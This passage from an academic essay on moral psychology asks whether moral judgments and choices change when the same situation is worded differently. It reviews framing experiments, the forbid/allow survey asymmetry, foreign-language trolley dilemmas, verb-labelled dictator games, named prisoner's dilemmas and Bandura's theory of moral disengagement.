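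Both averages are well below the original result. On the bell-curve scale, a fall from 72% to 22% is a shift of about 1.35, more than twice the average of 0.55 for the same problem. If 72% of people in an average experiment chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved, about 51% would choose it when it was described as deaths. That is a substantial change, but not the dramatic reversal the disease problem is famous for.

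For experiments in which the same people read both descriptions, McDonald and colleagues report d = 0.67. The two kinds of d have different denominators, so this doesn't mean that people are more inconsistent when they see both. How the figures compare depends on how closely a person's two ratings are correlated. If the ratings vary equally under both wordings and their correlation is r, then

d (within) = d (between) / √(2(1 − r)).

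If participants' ratings of the two descriptions correlate at 0.72, a between-subjects effect of 0.50 corresponds to a within-subjects effect of 0.67, even though the average shift in ratings is the same. If they correlate at 0.5, the two figures are directly comparable, and 0.67 would indicate a larger shift. Readers therefore need the correlations to tell which design found the larger effect.

### The dispute over the 80% figure

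Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of moral judgments stay the same when the frame changes seems to conflict with this evidence. She calculated it by subtracting the size of each framing effect from 100%. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), for instance, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When people read the version with a stranger as the buyer first, 88% judged lying to a friend to be worse. When they read the version with a friend first, 66% did. The difference is 22 points, so Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have given the same judgment in either order. Her average across the statistically significant effects was 79.8%, with individual results ranging from 60% to 96%.

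Demaree-Cotton replies to Sinnott-Armstrong that the mere existence of framing effects doesn't make moral intuitions unreliable, because a process can be open to some influence and still usually give the same answer. Sinnott-Armstrong had offered a 45% probability of error as a clear case of unreliability. A 20% chance that the frame determined the judgment is much lower, and Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think it low enough for a belief to be initially justified.

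She also suspects that the experiments overstate the problem, because they mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have no settled view. Research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. Order effects also don't appear in every dilemma. The order of presentation changes judgments about pulling a lever to divert a trolley, but several studies found no such change in judgments about pushing a man in front of it. Most people have a settled view on a rule like "do not steal", which seems a sensible reason not to generalise to it from the disease problem.

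Besides rejecting this use of group differences, McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies and that her method obscures differences between people and between kinds of judgment. They conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, and argue that even modest unreliability may be too much where a moral mistake could break up a family or inflame a political conflict.

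Their objection to the method is sound, but their own average does not support a lower figure. An effect of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of at most 20 percentage points between two groups. Demaree-Cotton's subtraction would then imply that at least 80% of judgments stay the same, which is her own estimate. With the corrected effect of 0.22, the difference is at most 9 points, and at least 91% of judgments would stay the same. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how far groups differ, but disagree on how many individual changes lie behind the difference, which cannot be determined from group averages.

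Demaree-Cotton's figure is weak evidence about paraphrase because it relies on order effects, and her selection of experiments weakens it further. She left out experiments on choice, so her table contains neither the disease problem nor Petrinovich and O'Neill's comparison of "saving" and "killing". The only remaining changes of wording replace a named character with "you", and she herself doubts that this is morally irrelevant. Readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about those of a stranger called Jim.

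Demaree-Cotton raises two complications for the majority version of the claim. First, an ordinary situation may contain several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgment, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. She notes that nobody had tested whether frames combine this way. Second, an average of 20% could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. Each person would keep most of her judgments in the first case, as the majority version requires, but in the second a minority would keep none. She suspects that the actual pattern is somewhere in between.

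### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers tested a much simpler rewording long before psychologists studied framing. Donald Rugg (1941) asked one group of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. According to Klein and colleagues, 62% said it should not allow the speeches, but only 46% said it should forbid them.

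*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a study of how the two verbs affect people's openness to argument, gives 75% and 54% for the same survey. These higher figures probably leave out respondents without an opinion, who would make up about 17% of one group and 15% of the other. Among those with an opinion, then, the gap was 21 points, and between 21% and 71% would have taken the opposite side if asked the other question. The gap equals a shift of about 0.57 on the bell-curve scale, close to the average for the disease problem.

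Klein and colleagues also replicated the difference between "forbid" and "not allow", but the effect is less uniform than Rugg's result suggests. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, review the earlier experiments and find that the size and even the direction of the effect vary from question to question. They summarise a meta-analysis by Bregje Holleman, who found a large average effect in the usual direction, but so much variation that some studies can be expected to find the reverse.

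A person who answers no to both questions seems to contradict herself, because if the government should not allow the speeches, it should forbid them. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, suggest that these respondents are mostly indifferent. Someone who doesn't care about the speeches wants neither to ban them nor to approve of them, so she rejects whichever proposal she hears. Hippler and Schwarz support this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

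Holleman gives a more general account, in which answering an attitude question takes at least two steps: a respondent works out what she thinks, then decides which of the available answers fits. Holleman (1999) used questions about environmental issues and ethnic groups to investigate which step is affected by the choice between "forbid" and "allow". In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), she concludes that the wording affects the later step. People asked about forbidding and people asked about allowing have similar attitudes, but they translate them into "yes" and "no" differently. She considers both questions equally valid measures of the underlying attitude.

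One can picture attitudes to the speeches as a line from warm support to fierce opposition. A respondent has to be fairly strongly opposed to say yes to "forbid", but only mildly opposed to say no to "allow". On this account, 54% of people in Rugg's survey were opposed enough to pass both thresholds, 25% passed neither, and the remaining 21% passed only the lower one. Those 21% would count as for or against the speeches depending on the wording, without changing their minds about them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes research by Chessa and Holleman (2007) that fits this picture, in which people seem to set a higher threshold for "forbid", perhaps because they want extra arguments before taking such an extreme position.

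Kamoen and colleagues provide indirect support for Holleman's view by studying judgments of text quality, a subject on which hardly anybody has moral norms. In 12 experiments, each with about 200 people, Dutch readers responded to either a positive statement, for example that a text was personal, or its negative counterpart, that the text was impersonal. For five of the thirteen pairs of adjectives, readers were more willing to disagree with the negative statement than to agree with the positive one. For "personal" and "impersonal", the difference was 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. If people answer this way about the style of a text, the similar pattern in Rugg's survey need not reflect anything special about their commitment to free speech.

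The forbid/allow difference shows that rewording changes people's answers, which is a premise of the argument against the universal claim, even though "forbid" and "not allow" are about as close in meaning as two expressions get. But if Holleman is right, people hold the same attitude under both wordings. A reversed survey answer is then poor evidence of a changed norm, because people may just need more conviction to say "yes" to one question than "no" to the other.

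The wording can still have real consequences. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) discusses online tools that ask voters about policies and match them with political parties. Such a tool may ask whether the city council should allow cars into the centre or whether it should ban them, and this seemingly arbitrary choice could affect which party it recommends. Swiss referendums on whether to ban minarets and, in the canton of St. Gallen, face coverings in public could instead have asked whether to allow them.

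The verb may also affect attitudes themselves once people start to consider arguments. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who had to consider forbidding one of these moved further from their initial attitude than those who had to consider allowing it, and they judged the arguments on both sides more evenly. The researchers suggest that "forbid" makes people wary and leads them to re-examine the issue. Holleman's explanation may therefore be right for a quick survey but incomplete for a long campaign, when voters have time to change their minds.

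### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) tested whether translation changes people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. In this version of the trolley problem, a train will kill five people unless someone stops it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to his death. The researchers had the text translated from English, checked the translations by having them translated back, and randomly assigned participants to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later.

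Among 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel, 20% of those who read the dilemma in their native language chose to push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. The share was higher in the foreign language in all four groups. None of the Koreans who read it in Korean chose to push, compared with 7.5% of those who read it in English. The largest difference, 10% versus 75%, was among only 18 people learning Hebrew, and Costa and colleagues attributed it to the group's small size. Without that group, the overall shares were 21% and 31%.

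A larger experiment with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English found a bigger difference, 18% in the native language against 44% in the foreign one. Between 26% and 62% of people would therefore have decided differently in the other language. The participants also answered the version in which a switch diverts the train from five people to one. Nearly the same share chose to use the switch in their native language (81%) as in the foreign one (80%).

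Costa and colleagues used these results to test some more mundane explanations. People who struggle with a foreign language might answer at random, which would push a low percentage up towards 50%. But about four in five participants would have had to guess to raise the figure from 18% to 44%. That much guessing would also have lowered the share who used the switch to about 56%, but it stayed at 80%. The participants also did not seem too confused to reason. Among those who also took a short logical reasoning test, 60% solved at least one of three problems in the foreign language, compared with 47% in their native language.

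People were more willing to push when they read in a foreign language, whether that language was English or Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% chose to push when they read Spanish and 47% when they read English. Among native English speakers, 18% chose to push when they read English and 40% when they read Spanish. Culture doesn't explain this pattern. If Spanish reminded people of a society that puts the group before the individual, it should have made everyone who read it more willing to push, including native speakers.

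Costa and colleagues favor emotional distance as the explanation. They suggest that a foreign language stirs weaker feelings, so people are less repelled by the thought of pushing a man to his death and give more weight to the number of lives saved. The switch dilemma is less upsetting to begin with, so a foreign language has less emotion to reduce. The effect was also smaller among participants who rated themselves more proficient, 20 points compared with 32, as one would expect if a language gains emotional force with practice. The comparison with the switch dilemma is not decisive, though, because four out of five people already choose to use the switch, which leaves limited room for an increase, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge.

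Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found a similar pattern among native Italian speakers. The share who thought it appropriate to push the man rose from 12.8% in Italian to 40% in German or English. The share who chose to use the switch rose from 53.8% to 67.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 53.8% baseline left plenty of room for an increase, but with only 104 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

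Later evidence points to a smaller effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review from 2024, reports a meta-analysis that found a significant effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, such as the footbridge dilemma. Even there, the effect was below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. If 20% of people would push the man in their native language, an effect of 0.2 would raise the share to only about 26%. The shift from 18% to 44% in the larger experiment by Costa and colleagues corresponds to an effect of around 0.76. Their result may be an unusually large instance of a small effect, so those percentages shouldn't be treated as typical.

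According to the review, the meta-analysis may mean that the effect is small and unreliable, or that a foreign language influences several things at once. Someone who pushes the man may care less about the rule against killing, or more about the five people on the track, and these are different changes even though they lead to the same answer. If a foreign language weakened both concerns, the changes could largely cancel out, and people's answers would not show that the norm had weakened. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) extends the claim to regional languages; a "deontological" judgment follows a rule such as "do not kill" even when breaking it would save more people.

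The foreign-language effect is also an odd example of sensitivity to wording. In the larger experiment, everyone who read the dilemma in Spanish read the same words, but those for whom Spanish was foreign were twice as likely to say they would push the man. That difference depends on the reader's history with the language rather than on the words, so the effect is more like that of a mood than that of a label. It still counts against the universal claim if a bilingual person would judge the same act differently in her two languages, since the translation keeps the meaning. But it gives no reason to expect her judgment to change when someone rewords the dilemma in her native language.

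A foreign language may make people less sensitive to other changes of wording. *Thinking in a Non-native Language*, a 2020 review, describes research in which bilinguals who read a problem in a foreign language were less influenced by its framing than those who read it in their native language.

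## Labels that change what people do

Ratings and survey answers cost people no money, whether or not they judge a "soft commission" more mildly than a bribe. Economic games come closer to testing conduct because participants take home the money they decide to keep. Experimenters can also print the payoffs beside each option, so participants can see who gets what even when an option has a softer name.

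### Six verbs for keeping fifty cents

Capraro and Vanzo's *The power of moral words* (2019) used a simplified dictator game. In the usual game, one person (the dictator) divides some money between herself and a stranger who has no say. In this version, the dictator could only keep all of $0.50 or give all of it to the stranger. Capraro and Vanzo recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them another $0.50 for taking part, so a participant who kept the money doubled her earnings.

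In one version, participants chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". They read that the first option would give them 50 cents and the other person nothing, and that the second would do the reverse. Other participants read the same text with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" in place of "steal". With the last three verbs, the generous option was to give, donate or boost, and the selfish option was not to.

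Before choosing, participants had to say which option would earn the most for them and which would earn the most for the other person. The survey ended for anyone who got either question wrong. After removing these people and repeat entries, Capraro and Vanzo had 567 participants, of whom 14.1% gave the money away. The share depended on the verb:

| Verb | Name for keeping the money | Gave the money away |
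|---|---|---|
| boost | "don't boost" | 5.0% |
| give | "don't give" | about 9% |
| donate | "don't donate" | about 12% |
| demand | "demand" | about 15% |
| take | "take" | about 15% |
| steal | "steal" | 29.5% |

Capraro and Vanzo state only the highest and lowest percentages, but the others can be calculated from their regression table. Under "boost", the odds of giving the money away were 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The coefficient from "boost" to "take" is 1.234, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4, to 0.18. This implies that about 15% of people gave the money away under "take".

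"Steal" produced significantly more giving than each of the other five verbs. The difference between "steal" and "boost" is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between "steal" and "take" is less certain, because it would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing fifteen pairs of verbs, but it is more informative. "Steal" and "boost" differ not only in tone but also in whether the selfish option is an act or an omission, and many people consider it worse to take something than to fail to give it. "Steal" and "take" both make keeping the money an act. They may still differ in meaning, since "steal" suggests that the 50 cents already belonged to the stranger, whereas the instructions describe the money only as "available".

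Agreeable words such as "donate" and "boost" did not make people generous. These words describe the generous option, so keeping the money becomes a failure to boost somebody, which hardly anyone would feel guilty about.

### How many people would switch

In the experiment, 29.5% of people gave the money away under "steal" and 5% did under "boost", so between 24.5% and 34.5% would have chosen differently under the other verb. This range is unusually narrow because so few people gave the money away under "boost". For "steal" and "take", the range is wider, from about 14% to 45%. These ranges ignore sampling error. If the six groups were about equal in size, only about 95 people read each verb, and the 29.5% for "steal" has a margin of error of about 9 points.

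Replacing "take" with "steal" shifts behaviour by about 0.48 on the bell-curve scale. That is close to the effect of "soft commission" on judgments of bribery and to the average effect of valence framing before correction for publication bias. So at least in this game, changing one word affected behaviour about as much as rewording usually affects judgments in published studies.

By the same arithmetic, between 65.5% and 70.5% of people would keep the money under both "boost" and "steal". Most people therefore act the same way whichever verb they read, which fits the majority version of the claim that norms survive rewording. But most of them do so by keeping the money, which one would not expect if a norm against stealing were guiding them.

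About 70% of the participants who read "steal" chose an option with that name. Some may have cared more about 50 cents than about the rule against stealing. Others may have thought that taking the money wasn't stealing, because the game's rules allowed it. If so, they judged the choice by the facts rather than the word, as the defender of stable norms would predict. We can't tell from their choices which explanation is right. The choices of the 15% who gave the money away under "take" are also hard to interpret, because generosity alone could explain them.

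The amount at stake was small. Capraro and Vanzo note that wording might matter less when people have a lot to lose, since some studies find less generosity at very high stakes. The participants also did not choose the verb, whereas people outside the laboratory can usually describe what they are doing in whatever words suit them.

### Moral ratings that match the choices

Standard economic theories of generosity assume that people care only about who ends up with how much, so they predict the same behaviour under all six verbs. Capraro and Vanzo propose that people also have moral preferences. In their account, a participant compares how right it seems to give the money away with how right it seems to keep it, and gives it away only if the difference is large enough to make up for losing 50 cents.

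This explains why a change of verb affects only some people. Whatever the verb, someone who cares very little about acting rightly keeps the money, and someone who cares a great deal gives it away. A slightly worse name for keeping the money is enough to change the decision of people in between.

To test the idea, Capraro and Vanzo recruited 221 new participants who made no decision about money. They read all six versions of the game and rated both options in each, from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". The new group mattered because people who had already kept the money might have changed their moral opinions to justify it.

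Capraro and Vanzo converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and subtracted the rating of the selfish option from that of the generous one. Their regressions imply that this difference, called the moral gap here, was larger than for "boost" by about 0.11 for "give", 0.16 for "donate", 0.28 for "demand", 0.44 for "take" and 0.77 for "steal". The verbs fall in the same order when ranked by how often they led people to give the money away.

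The evidence here is that the moral ratings and the choices follow the same order. In the preprint, Capraro and Vanzo also report that, for every pair of verbs, the moral gap predicts choices at the same level of statistical significance as the verb itself. This result is guaranteed, because with only two verbs the average moral gap takes only two values, so a regression on the gap is the regression on the verb with its scale changed. In the results section of the published version, they claim only that the choices parallel the ratings. Six matching averages make the explanation plausible, but they cannot show that the moral ratings caused the choices.

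The ratings also bear on the recognition version of the claim. Each rater saw all six verbs, and every version stated the same two outcomes, so an attentive rater could see that "stealing" the 50 cents and "not boosting" the other participant had the same result for both people. Yet on average, raters thought the choice mattered more morally when keeping the money was called stealing.

It's unclear how much this proves. The question was "how would you judge the choice: to steal?", and some people may have answered it about stealing in general. Others may have assumed that someone who asks about six verbs in a row expects six different answers. We also can't tell from the averages how many raters changed their verdict from wrong to right.

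### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

A label can also name the whole situation instead of one of the acts. The best-known example involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

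Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. Players cooperated more in the Community Game, both in the first round and overall. Other people who predicted the players' moves from their reputations failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors and greatly underestimated the name's effect. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence against theories in which only the payoffs count.

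But a player's best or fairest move may depend on what she expects from the other player. Many people are willing to cooperate only if they think the other person will. The name "Community Game" could lead such a person to expect cooperation, and so to cooperate herself, without valuing it any more than before.

Capraro and Vanzo cite an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) that supports this objection. Ellingsen's team also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in an otherwise identical "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other responded, and also when only one of the two players controlled her own move. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name works by helping players predict each other's moves.

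Other experiments confirm that labels influence expectations. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, the names used by Liberman and colleagues seem to have changed what players believed about the other player as well as what they did. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (2010) covers public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund. The frames changed how much people contributed, how much they expected others to contribute, and what they thought others expected of them.

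The direction of the effect varies, however. In the same public goods experiments, people contributed more under a neutral label than under a "community" label. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game when players moved one after another over repeated rounds. The label had no remaining effect in an analysis that controlled for players' expectations. That fits the view of Ellingsen and colleagues, but a statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than a change in the rules, because people who have decided to be generous may then convince themselves that others will be generous too.

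*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* tried to determine whether a label changes how much people care about others' payoffs or what they expect others to do. It measured both in each participant. Both predicted how much people contributed to a common fund, but the framing had mixed effects, so the results don't show that a label changes both.

A label can change what a player does without changing her norm. Suppose she follows the rule "cooperate with people who cooperate". If she cooperates in the Community Game and defects in the Wall Street Game because the names lead her to expect different behaviour from her partner, she has followed the same rule both times. An experiment meant to show that a norm itself depends on wording needs to rule out this explanation.

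### Games in which expectations cannot matter

The dictator game largely rules it out, because the stranger makes no choice for the dictator to predict. In *Do people care about social context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) therefore used dictator games in three large experiments, and found that social framing made no difference to behaviour.

This can be reconciled with the effect of "steal". In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, giving rates for the four verbs between "boost" and "steal" ranged from about 9% to 15%, with no significant differences among them. Mild labels may therefore have little influence on dictators, while a word that accuses them of a moral violation has a noticeable one. Since the clear effect comes mainly from one harsh word, a large replication with several equally harsh words would help.

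The ultimatum game provides further evidence that wording can affect a choice even when the person choosing has nothing left to predict. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other can refuse a bad offer at a cost to both. The second player has already seen the offer when she decides. *Human behaviour through a LENS* describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2017), who called the refusal either "rejecting the proposer's offer" or "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money was the same, but people refused low offers more often when refusing was called "rejecting". According to Capraro and Vanzo, moral concerns appear to explain the difference. Reducing someone's payoff sounds like harming him, while rejecting an offer sounds like something anyone may do.

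Capraro and Rand (2018) asked people to choose between an equal distribution of money and one with a larger total, and described one or the other as the "nice" thing to do. People typically chose whichever option had the favourable description. Recipients could not respond, so expectations about another player's next move don't explain the result. However, people may have had no firm view on whether equality or a larger total is better, in which case the description filled a gap in their norms rather than overriding one. They may also have taken the description as a sign of what the experimenters approved of.

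### Measuring what others consider appropriate

The dictator in a dictator game may care what others would think, even though no one can respond. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, developed a way to measure social norms separately from behaviour. They define a social norm as a shared perception of how appropriate an action is. In their view, norms apply to actions rather than outcomes, so two actions with the same outcome can fall under different norms.

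In Krupka and Weber's method, participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They are paid extra if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their session. A participant who wants the money should therefore report what she thinks most people would say, even if she privately disagrees. The method works only if people share a view of what is appropriate and rely on it to match each other.

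Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people to rate actions in two dictator games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and can give any of it to another person, who has nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both games. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1:

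| Final division (dictator, other) | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | give $0 | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | give or take $0 | 0.93 |

For a final division of $6 and $4, the most common verdict changed from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate".

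Krupka and Weber then had 212 other students play one of the two games with real money, 106 of them as dictators. Dictators left the other person with $2.46 on average in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Excluding the few who left the other person with more than half, 17% chose an equal split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game.

To connect the ratings to the choices, Krupka and Weber assume that a person values an action a according to

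u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money she ends up with, N(a) is the appropriateness rating, and β and γ are how much she cares about each. They estimated β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858. Moving from the lowest possible rating to the highest raises N by 2, so it is worth 2γ/β, or $5.66, to a typical dictator.

A dictator who splits the money equally instead of keeping $8 gives up $3. In the standard game, the equal split is more appropriate by 0.87 + 0.44 = 1.31 points, which is worth about $3.71 to her. In the bully game, the difference is 1.60 points, worth about $4.53. The equal split is the better choice in both games, but by a larger margin in the bully game, so fewer people should depart from it there.

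The estimated weight people put on appropriateness did not differ significantly between the two games. Krupka and Weber also found broadly similar trade-offs between money and appropriateness in data from earlier dictator experiments, with a combined estimate of about $5. On this account, people are equally willing to pay to act appropriately in every version, and the description determines which acts count as appropriate. This is close to the view that a norm is a standing disposition that some descriptions engage more than others.

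But the bully game differs from the standard game in more than wording. The stranger starts with $5 in an envelope, so a dictator who ends up with $8 has taken $3 of the stranger's money. Someone with a norm against taking other people's money has good reason to treat the two games differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that norms concern acts than that they depend on wording.

### Failures to find a difference between giving and taking

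Like Swope and colleagues (2008) before them, Krupka and Weber found that dictators were more generous when the game involved taking. According to Capraro and Vanzo, at least five later studies did not, including the one by Dreber and colleagues. Capraro and Vanzo's own result was inconclusive. About 15% gave the money away under "take" and 9% under "give", but their estimate is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of giving under "take" to odds more than four times as high. One such result is weak evidence, but the repeated failures to find a difference suggest that any general effect on generosity is small or unreliable.

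Some studies could also miss an effect by looking only at averages. The ratings in Krupka and Weber's experiment predict more equal splits in the bully game, but also that people who do take will more often take everything, since taking even a little is already rated inappropriate. These changes pull the average in opposite directions, so the ratings don't predict that people will share more overall. In the experiment, the share of dictators who left the other person between $1 and $4 fell from 46% in the standard game to 28% in the bully game.

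The ratings have replicated better than the behaviour. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating task with a representative sample of 751 Americans and compared five ways of asking. In some versions, participants guessed other people's ratings, with or without payment for correct guesses; in another, they gave their own view of what was socially appropriate. With every method, people rated taking as less appropriate than giving when the final division favoured the dictator.

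The gap was about 0.22 points on the scale from −1 to 1 with the original method, and about 0.43 when people gave their own view. Huffman and colleagues suspect that having to guess what others will guess makes answers less sensitive to the situation. About half of the people given the original task or its unpaid version misunderstood it at first, although their eventual ratings were similar to those from 2013. *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021) also tested the method on more than 3,000 people by giving them other obvious ways to match their answers. The method held up well, especially where people had clear expectations about appropriate behaviour.

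Huffman and colleagues used their new ratings to predict the choices that Krupka and Weber's students had made, rather than running the dictator games again. Their study therefore confirms that people judge taking more harshly than giving, but it doesn't show whether this judgment changes how much money people keep.

### Preferences over descriptions

Some theorists have concluded that economics should change its basic assumption that people value an option only by what each person receives. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), whom Capraro and Vanzo cite, defined games in which an option's value can also depend on the language that describes the game. "Steal 50 cents" and "don't boost the other participant" can then have different values even though they lead to the same payoffs. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) argues for such models.

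Because such a model may give every sentence its own value, it can accommodate almost any effect of wording. This is also a weakness, since the model can't predict anything until somebody has measured how people react to the words. *Human behaviour through a LENS* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the language of a decision evokes emotions and norms, and these determine the choice. Capraro and Vanzo took a similar approach when they used one group's moral ratings to explain another group's behaviour.

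*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) compared people's decisions in a "lemons" market with their decisions under a neutral description with similar payoffs. In a lemons market, sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the goods, so they can profit by passing off bad goods as good ones. The researchers inferred different preferences from the two sets of decisions. They suggest that the market frame may have made people more competitive. They add that expectations should also matter when buyers and sellers are both active, and that frames may affect those expectations too.

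Beliefs about others could even partly explain the effect of "steal". A dictator doesn't need to predict what the stranger will do, but she may take the word as a sign that other people, including the experimenter, would disapprove if she kept the money. Capraro and Vanzo asked their raters what was right "from a moral point of view", which doesn't separate a person's own conscience from her sense of what others condemn. The verb clearly led some people to give up money they would otherwise have kept, but some of them may have done so because they expected disapproval, not because their own view of what was wrong had changed.

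## Moral disengagement and the words people choose for their own acts

In the money game with changed verbs, the experimenters chose what to call keeping the money, but outside the laboratory the person who keeps it usually chooses. A boy who rides off on a neighbour's bicycle can tell himself that he is borrowing it. He knows all the facts, so the word can't hide them from him the way "facilitating payment" can hide a bribe from a shareholder. Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is an attempt to explain how the word might still help him, even while he goes on believing that stealing is wrong.

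### How people escape self-reproach

Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, complain that psychologists have studied how people reason about moral dilemmas much more than how they behave. Their own theory, which is about behaviour, starts with a child learning standards of right and wrong from what adults teach her, how people react to her conduct, and the standards she sees others apply to themselves. She then monitors what she does and judges it against those standards, taking the circumstances into account. She feels self-respect if she has met them and guilt if she hasn't. These reactions are her self-sanctions, and because she can foresee them, they influence her before she acts. If she finds a purse on a bench, she leaves it there partly because she knows how she would feel about herself if she took it.

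Bandura and colleagues depart from the ordinary idea of a conscience by denying that it constantly supervises people. Bandura (2002) explains in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that self-sanctions operate only when something activates them, and that people can disengage them from particular acts. The same standards can therefore permit different conduct. The boy may feel guilty whenever he thinks of shoplifting and feel nothing about the bicycle, without having changed his opinion of theft. The argument against the universal claim depends on cases like this.

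Self-sanctions can fail at four points. A boy who takes something from another boy can recast the act ("I only borrowed it"), his responsibility ("my friends made me"), the consequences ("he won't miss it") or the victim ("he's a creep"). Bandura and colleagues think recasting the act is the most effective, because someone who sees harm as serving a good cause can feel proud of it as well as avoid guilt.

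### Eight mechanisms, and which of them need words

The theory divides these four escapes into eight mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the person does | Does it depend on wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | In part |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a milder name | Yes |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | In part |
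| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to orders or social pressure | No |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group | No |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disbelieves the harm | No |
| Dehumanisation | Regards the victim as less than human | In part |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victim or the circumstances responsible | No |

Euphemistic labelling is the only mechanism of moral disengagement that consists entirely of word choice. *Moral Disengagement: The Evidence*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, repeats Bandura's example of an executioner who thinks of his role as "babysitting". The word need not be false, since somebody may well have to sit with the prisoner, but it leaves out the killing.

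Moral justification usually adds a reason, as in "I hit him to protect my sister" instead of "I hit him." If the reason is true, the listener has good grounds to judge the blow more mildly. Wording matters mainly when a single word conveys the reason, as when a general speaks of "liberating" a town.

Advantageous comparison is closer to a framing effect, because it changes what the act is compared with but not how the act is described. A thief who points out that other people steal much more may be right about them, but we learn nothing new about his own theft.

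Dehumanisation often works through names for the victim. *Effects of Labeling and Group Category of Evaluators on Evaluations of Aggression* cites research by Mika Haritos-Fatouros, according to which people felt allowed to treat a victim brutally once somebody called him a "worm". It also mentions that Hutus called Tutsis "cockroaches" during the conflict between them. These words are dysphemisms for people rather than euphemisms for acts, and they are poor examples of paraphrase, since a man who calls his neighbour a cockroach means more than that the neighbour is a Tutsi. A person can also dehumanise someone without any special word, for instance by never thinking about what the victim feels.

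The other four mechanisms depend on beliefs about who decided, who took part, how much harm resulted and who provoked it. An employee who thinks her manager is responsible for a fraud will think so whatever she calls it. So even if moral disengagement is common, most of it may have little to do with rewording.

### Evidence that a softer name releases aggression

Bandura and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment, published by Edward Diener and four co-authors in 1975, as evidence for their claim about euphemism. They say that people behaved much more aggressively when assaulting somebody had a sanitised label than when it was called "aggression", but they do not give the size of the difference.

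The title of the 1975 paper names three factors: altered responsibility, cognitive set and modelling. Modelling means copying behaviour seen in someone else. A cognitive set is a way of approaching a task, which presumably covers the label but is broader. If a participant learns that hitting someone is part of a game, she may infer that the other person has agreed to it and won't get hurt. She would then hit harder because her beliefs about the situation had changed, and her norm against hurting people could still be working normally.

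In Bandura's account, a label has its effect by preventing self-reproach. But a participant might equally conclude from a mild label that the experimenter approves, and so stop worrying about what he will think of her. That would remove a social sanction but leave her self-sanctions in place. Bandura and colleagues acknowledge that the early laboratory studies had no measure of moral disengagement. Researchers had presumed, without testing it, that people were excusing themselves.

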